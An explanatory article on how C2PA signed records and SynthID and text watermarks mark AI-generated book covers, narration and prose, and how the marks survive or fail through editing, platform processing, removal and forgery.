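The law now requires many toolmakers to mark what their generators produce. The mark helps buyers only if it survives until the shop receives the work and the shop checks for it. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes two marks on a picture made with ChatGPT, such as a novelist's book cover: signed provenance metadata in the C2PA format and a watermark made with Google's SynthID technology. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also put SynthID watermarks in supported audio, such as synthetic narration made with its tools.

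### How a signed record works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, calls its signed records Content Credentials. According to its *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), a generator records that the file is new, that AI made it, which tool made it and when.

The generator also computes a hash of the picture, a number that changes if even one pixel changes. It adds the hash to the record and signs the record with a private key, a secret number that only the signer has. When someone opens the cover in software that supports C2PA, the software recomputes the hash, compares it with the one in the record, and uses the signer's public key to check that nobody has altered the record.

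If both checks succeed and the signer is on C2PA's list of trusted signers, the result is "trusted". If they succeed but the signer may not be on the list, the result is only "valid". The software may also find no record. A successful check shows only who signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. C2PA points out that it does not make the record true. The software also doesn't examine the picture for signs of AI.

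### From the generator to the product page

The novelist's designer now adds a title to the cover. Adobe's Photoshop supports C2PA, so it can sign a new record that lists the generated picture as an "ingredient" and includes the old record. An editor that doesn't support C2PA may drop the record when the designer saves the file, or leave the old record attached to a picture that no longer matches the hash. In the second case, the check fails as it would after malicious tampering.

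The shop can also lose the record when it makes smaller copies of a cover for search results and phones, because the software that does this often strips metadata. *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026), from IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, describes the records as "removable by design", because many tools have legitimate reasons to delete metadata.

A narration goes through similar stages:

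| Stage | Cover made with ChatGPT | Narration made with OpenAI's tools |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Signed record and watermark | Watermark |
| Editing | A screenshot, a resize or a new file format can remove the record | Joining chapters and exporting them may weaken the watermark |
| Upload | The shop can read both marks or ignore them | The shop can check for the watermark or ignore it |
| The shop's copies | Resizing often strips the record | Conversion for streaming may weaken the watermark |
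| Sale | A shopper can save the picture and test it | A listener using an app may have no file to test |

A shop that reads the marks at upload can store the information and show it on the product page. The marks then have to survive only until the upload, and the shop's own software can strip them afterwards without affecting the label.

A missing record does not show who made a work, since a human illustrator's software may not support C2PA. C2PA's advice on missing records is not entirely consistent. Its explainer gives "Maybe" as the answer to whether people should distrust media without credentials, while its deployment guidance recommends caution. IPTC hopes that a missing record will eventually be a reason for doubt in itself. Illustrators who work on paper would then be in the same position as authors without a human-made certificate.

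### A watermark made of word choices

Writers usually copy and paste chatbot prose into a manuscript, which loses any record attached to a file. A text watermark survives copying because it is a pattern in the words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple version.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, the watermarking software uses the previous token and a secret rule to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then makes the green tokens more likely. Suppose the model is continuing "The night was" and gives "dark", "cold", "quiet" and "still" a 25% chance each, but only "cold" is green. At the strength used in the paper's opening example, the watermark raises the chance of "cold" to 71%. But after "Barack", the model is almost certain to write "Obama" whichever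 list "Obama" is on, so that word provides almost no evidence of a watermark.

Anyone with the secret rule can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, without access to the model. The test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(T × γ × (1 − γ))

where G is the number of green tokens, T is the number of tokens tested and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The top line is the surplus of green tokens over the average for unmarked text. The bottom line is the typical size of random variation in the count.

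In the paper's example, a passage of 36 tokens contains 28 green ones, and a quarter of the vocabulary is green. Unmarked text of that length would contain nine green tokens on average, so the passage has 19 extra. Dividing 19 by the standard deviation, √(36 × 0.25 × 0.75) or about 2.6, gives a z of 7.3. Kirchenbauer and colleagues count a text as marked if z is above 4. In theory, that threshold wrongly flags about three in 100,000 unmarked texts.

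*A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the real error rate is higher than the formula gives, because the formula only approximates how the counts vary. For the 36-token passage, the original paper puts the chance of a coincidence at about one in 17 trillion, while an exact calculation gives about one in 22 billion. Both are negligible for a single passage, but a shop that tests hundreds of thousands of books a month would do better to calculate its threshold exactly.

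### Why a novel gives stronger evidence than a paragraph

If the share of green tokens stays the same, z grows with the square root of the length. With a quarter of the vocabulary on the green list, the scores are:

| Tokens tested | z if 50% are green | z if 27% are green |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 18 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 183 | 15 |

The last column could represent a text that an author has rewritten so heavily that only a slight surplus remains. The test misses the watermark in 1,000 tokens of such a text but easily detects it in a whole novel.

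Longer texts also contain more repetition, which can make human writing look watermarked. A fantasy novel may repeat a character's full name 2,000 times, and if the surname happens to be green after the first name, a simple count adds 2,000 green tokens to a book a person wrote. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once, which matters more for novels than for the short passages in their experiments.

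Google's chatbot Gemini uses a different method, called tournament sampling, which is described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024). In the paper's simplest example, the model draws eight candidates for the next token, and these compete in pairs over three rounds. In each round, a secret function gives every candidate a score of 0 or 1, and the higher score wins, with ties settled at random. The final winner goes into the text. Unmarked text should score about 0.5 on average and marked text higher, and the difference becomes clearer as the text gets longer.

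Google compared users' ratings of about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini answers in live traffic and found no significant difference. Toolmakers therefore have little reason to leave out a text watermark for the sake of quality.

### How much rewriting a text watermark survives

Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that changing 200 tokens in a marked passage of 1,000 still leaves a z-score of about 6.3 in their strictest version, even if the editor knows the secret rule. In a follow-up by most of the same researchers, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), people thoroughly paraphrased marked text. The watermark was still detectable after an average of 800 tokens, or a few pages of a novel, at a false positive rate of one in 100,000.

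Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, used another design and detected the watermark in as few as 35 tokens after random changes to 40–50% of them. But with Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, they could detect it in only about a quarter of the answers, which were typically around 100 tokens long. Alpaca's answers had fewer plausible options for each word, which made the watermark harder to detect.

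These experiments used models that are now old. Dathathri and colleagues note that more advanced models tend to give one next word most of the probability, which weakens a watermark, and that paraphrasing the text with another language model weakens it further. Watermarks should work better in fiction than in factual answers, since a story can usually continue in many ways, and a novel is long enough to make up for a weak signal.

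For now, though, a shop can't easily run such a test on a manuscript. The public checkers from Google and OpenAI accept pictures and audio but not text. OpenAI began extending its marks to text in October 2026, but only in the EU. If an American novelist uploads a book with text and a cover made with ChatGPT, Amazon could use OpenAI's checker on the cover but not on the text.

### Marks in pictures and sound

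An image watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels, as heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?* explains. An audio watermark makes similarly small changes to the sound. In a simple design, the detector adds up thousands of these changes, so the pattern accumulates while ordinary variation in the picture or sound mostly cancels out. A full-size picture or a whole chapter therefore gives stronger evidence than a thumbnail or a few seconds of speech.

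A watermark can also help recover a lost record. It holds only a little data, but the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* describes using it to carry a short identifier and the location of a stored copy of the record. If a shop's software strips the metadata from the cover, the watermark can still lead to that copy.

Watermarks are more likely to survive small edits than large ones. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) warns that SynthID may fail after heavy compression, strong filters or substantial editing, and found that it missed a photograph of a screen showing a Google-generated picture. The EBU also cites a Reuters test from July 2026 in which Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own pictures after cropping. Meta replied that its watermark should survive common edits but could disappear if a picture is heavily cropped. These results matter to shops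 because book covers are often cropped and compressed, but none of the tests gives a failure rate.

OpenAI's announcement gives no figures for how well its audio watermark survives conversion or changes in speed. Audiobook shops would need those figures, because producers routinely edit and convert recordings.

The marks are also useless without a detector that can read them. For *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked at 13 companies in August 2026, including ElevenLabs and Suno, and ran 243 tests. Seven companies appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test picture from the company's own generator.

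Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* says that its public detector recognises pictures, video and audio from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, and will soon cover Apple. ElevenLabs is not on that list, although InfoQ (2026) names it among the companies adopting SynthID, so a shop can't rely on the detector to catch an ElevenLabs narration. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google bars bulk queries, so a large shop would need a direct connection to the system. OpenAI offers one for its own checker, and in May 2026 Google was inviting organisations to apply for early access.

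### What platforms did with marked files

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025) reported a test of eight social media platforms using one video from OpenAI's Sora that had a C2PA record. All eight stripped the record. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to see.

Indicator, a publication about digital deception, ran two larger audits. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* gives the results of the second:

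| Audit | What the testers uploaded | What the platforms labelled |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video, to eight platforms | One of eight uploads |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts, on five platforms | 169 posts (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 pictures and videos, on five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% of pictures |

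Indicator found in its first audit that Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators. By its second audit, every platform except Instagram had improved.

In many of the remaining failures, the mark survived but the platform could not read it. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Google put their AI statements in C2PA records, while Meta used ordinary photo metadata. LinkedIn read only C2PA records, so it recognised pictures from OpenAI and Google but not from Meta. Pinterest read both formats but could not interpret Google's more complex version of C2PA, so it recognised pictures from OpenAI and Meta but not from Google. Each platform could read the marks of two of the three generators, which would explain why both scored 67%.

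These audits covered social networks, and shops may do better or worse. Researchers could test a shop the same way by uploading marked covers and recordings through ordinary seller accounts, then checking the product pages for a notice and the published files for the marks. Amazon would be an obvious first choice. It sits on C2PA's steering committee, but membership doesn't show whether its Kindle store reads the records on covers.

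### Carelessness, deceit and silence

When a shop's software strips records by accident, the remedy is mostly technical. IPTC says most systems that deliver web images can keep metadata if operators configure them to, and it recommends signing every resized copy. Shops could also ask designers to upload the original export instead of a screenshot.

Better settings will not stop a seller who removes a mark to pass off a generated cover as hand-drawn. EBU reports that internet users have already built tools said to remove SynthID watermarks. A more durable watermark makes removal harder and so raises the chance of getting caught (p in the first section's inequality), but this deters only sellers who have something to lose. A shop can't punish a seller just because a mark is missing. It could compare the cover's fingerprint, a number calculated from how the picture looks, with those of known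 AI pictures. A match would suggest that the cover came from a generator and had lost its mark, but it wouldn't show who removed it.

Better settings or a stronger watermark won't help if a shop receives the mark intact but doesn't tell buyers. Indicator quotes Adobe's Andy Parsons as saying that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. Amazon treats its Kindle declarations similarly. A shop that expects a label to reduce sales has a reason not to show one, so the remedy is a duty to display the information, backed by repeated audits. California's duty on large platforms probably won't extend to bookshops or game stores.

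### False marks on human work

A genuine watermark can mislead a shop about how much of a picture AI made. SynthID marks pictures that Google's AI has edited as well as those it has generated, and Google's detector can report that a file was "created or edited with Google AI". An illustrator who paints a cover by hand and then extends the sky with Google's AI could therefore get the same result as someone who generated the whole picture. A C2PA record can distinguish the two because it can list each edit and whether AI made it. If a shop finds only a watermark, it should ask the illustrator what the AI did before it adds a label.

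People can also forge marks. Dathathri and colleagues list "spoofing" as an unsolved weakness of text watermarks. Someone who works out a generator's pattern could produce text that the detector wrongly attributes to it. A rival could also copy a watermark from a generated image onto an illustrator's painting. The Content Authenticity Initiative, in *The three pillars of provenance that make up durable Content Credentials*, proposes using the fingerprint in the signed record to catch this. If the watermark on a painting of a horse leads to the record of a generated castle, the fingerprints will not match.

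A signed record is harder to forge, because the forger would need a trusted signer's private key. Anyone can sign a false record with their own key, but if that key isn't on C2PA's list, the record will be at most "valid", not "trusted". A shop that wants to be fair to human artists should therefore give a trusted record more weight than a watermark alone.

### Generators that leave no mark

Some AI works are never marked in the first place. The Washington Post found that the version of Sora for software developers added neither a visible watermark nor a C2PA record. People can also download open models and run them on their own computers, where, as Dathathri and colleagues note, it is difficult to make anyone apply a watermark.

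Suppose a shop receives 100 AI-generated covers and 100 human-made ones. If generators mark 60 of the AI covers and half of those marks survive, the shop identifies 30. Of the 170 covers without a readable mark, 70 are AI-generated, or 41%. The share was 50% before checking, so a missing mark is very weak evidence of human work. If 90 of the AI covers arrived with readable marks, the AI-generated share of the unmarked covers would fall to 9%, and a missing mark would be fairly good evidence. But sellers who want to hide their use of AI would be the most likely to choose a generator that adds no mark, so the evidence would be weakest for covers sold as hand-painted, where buyers have the most reason to care.
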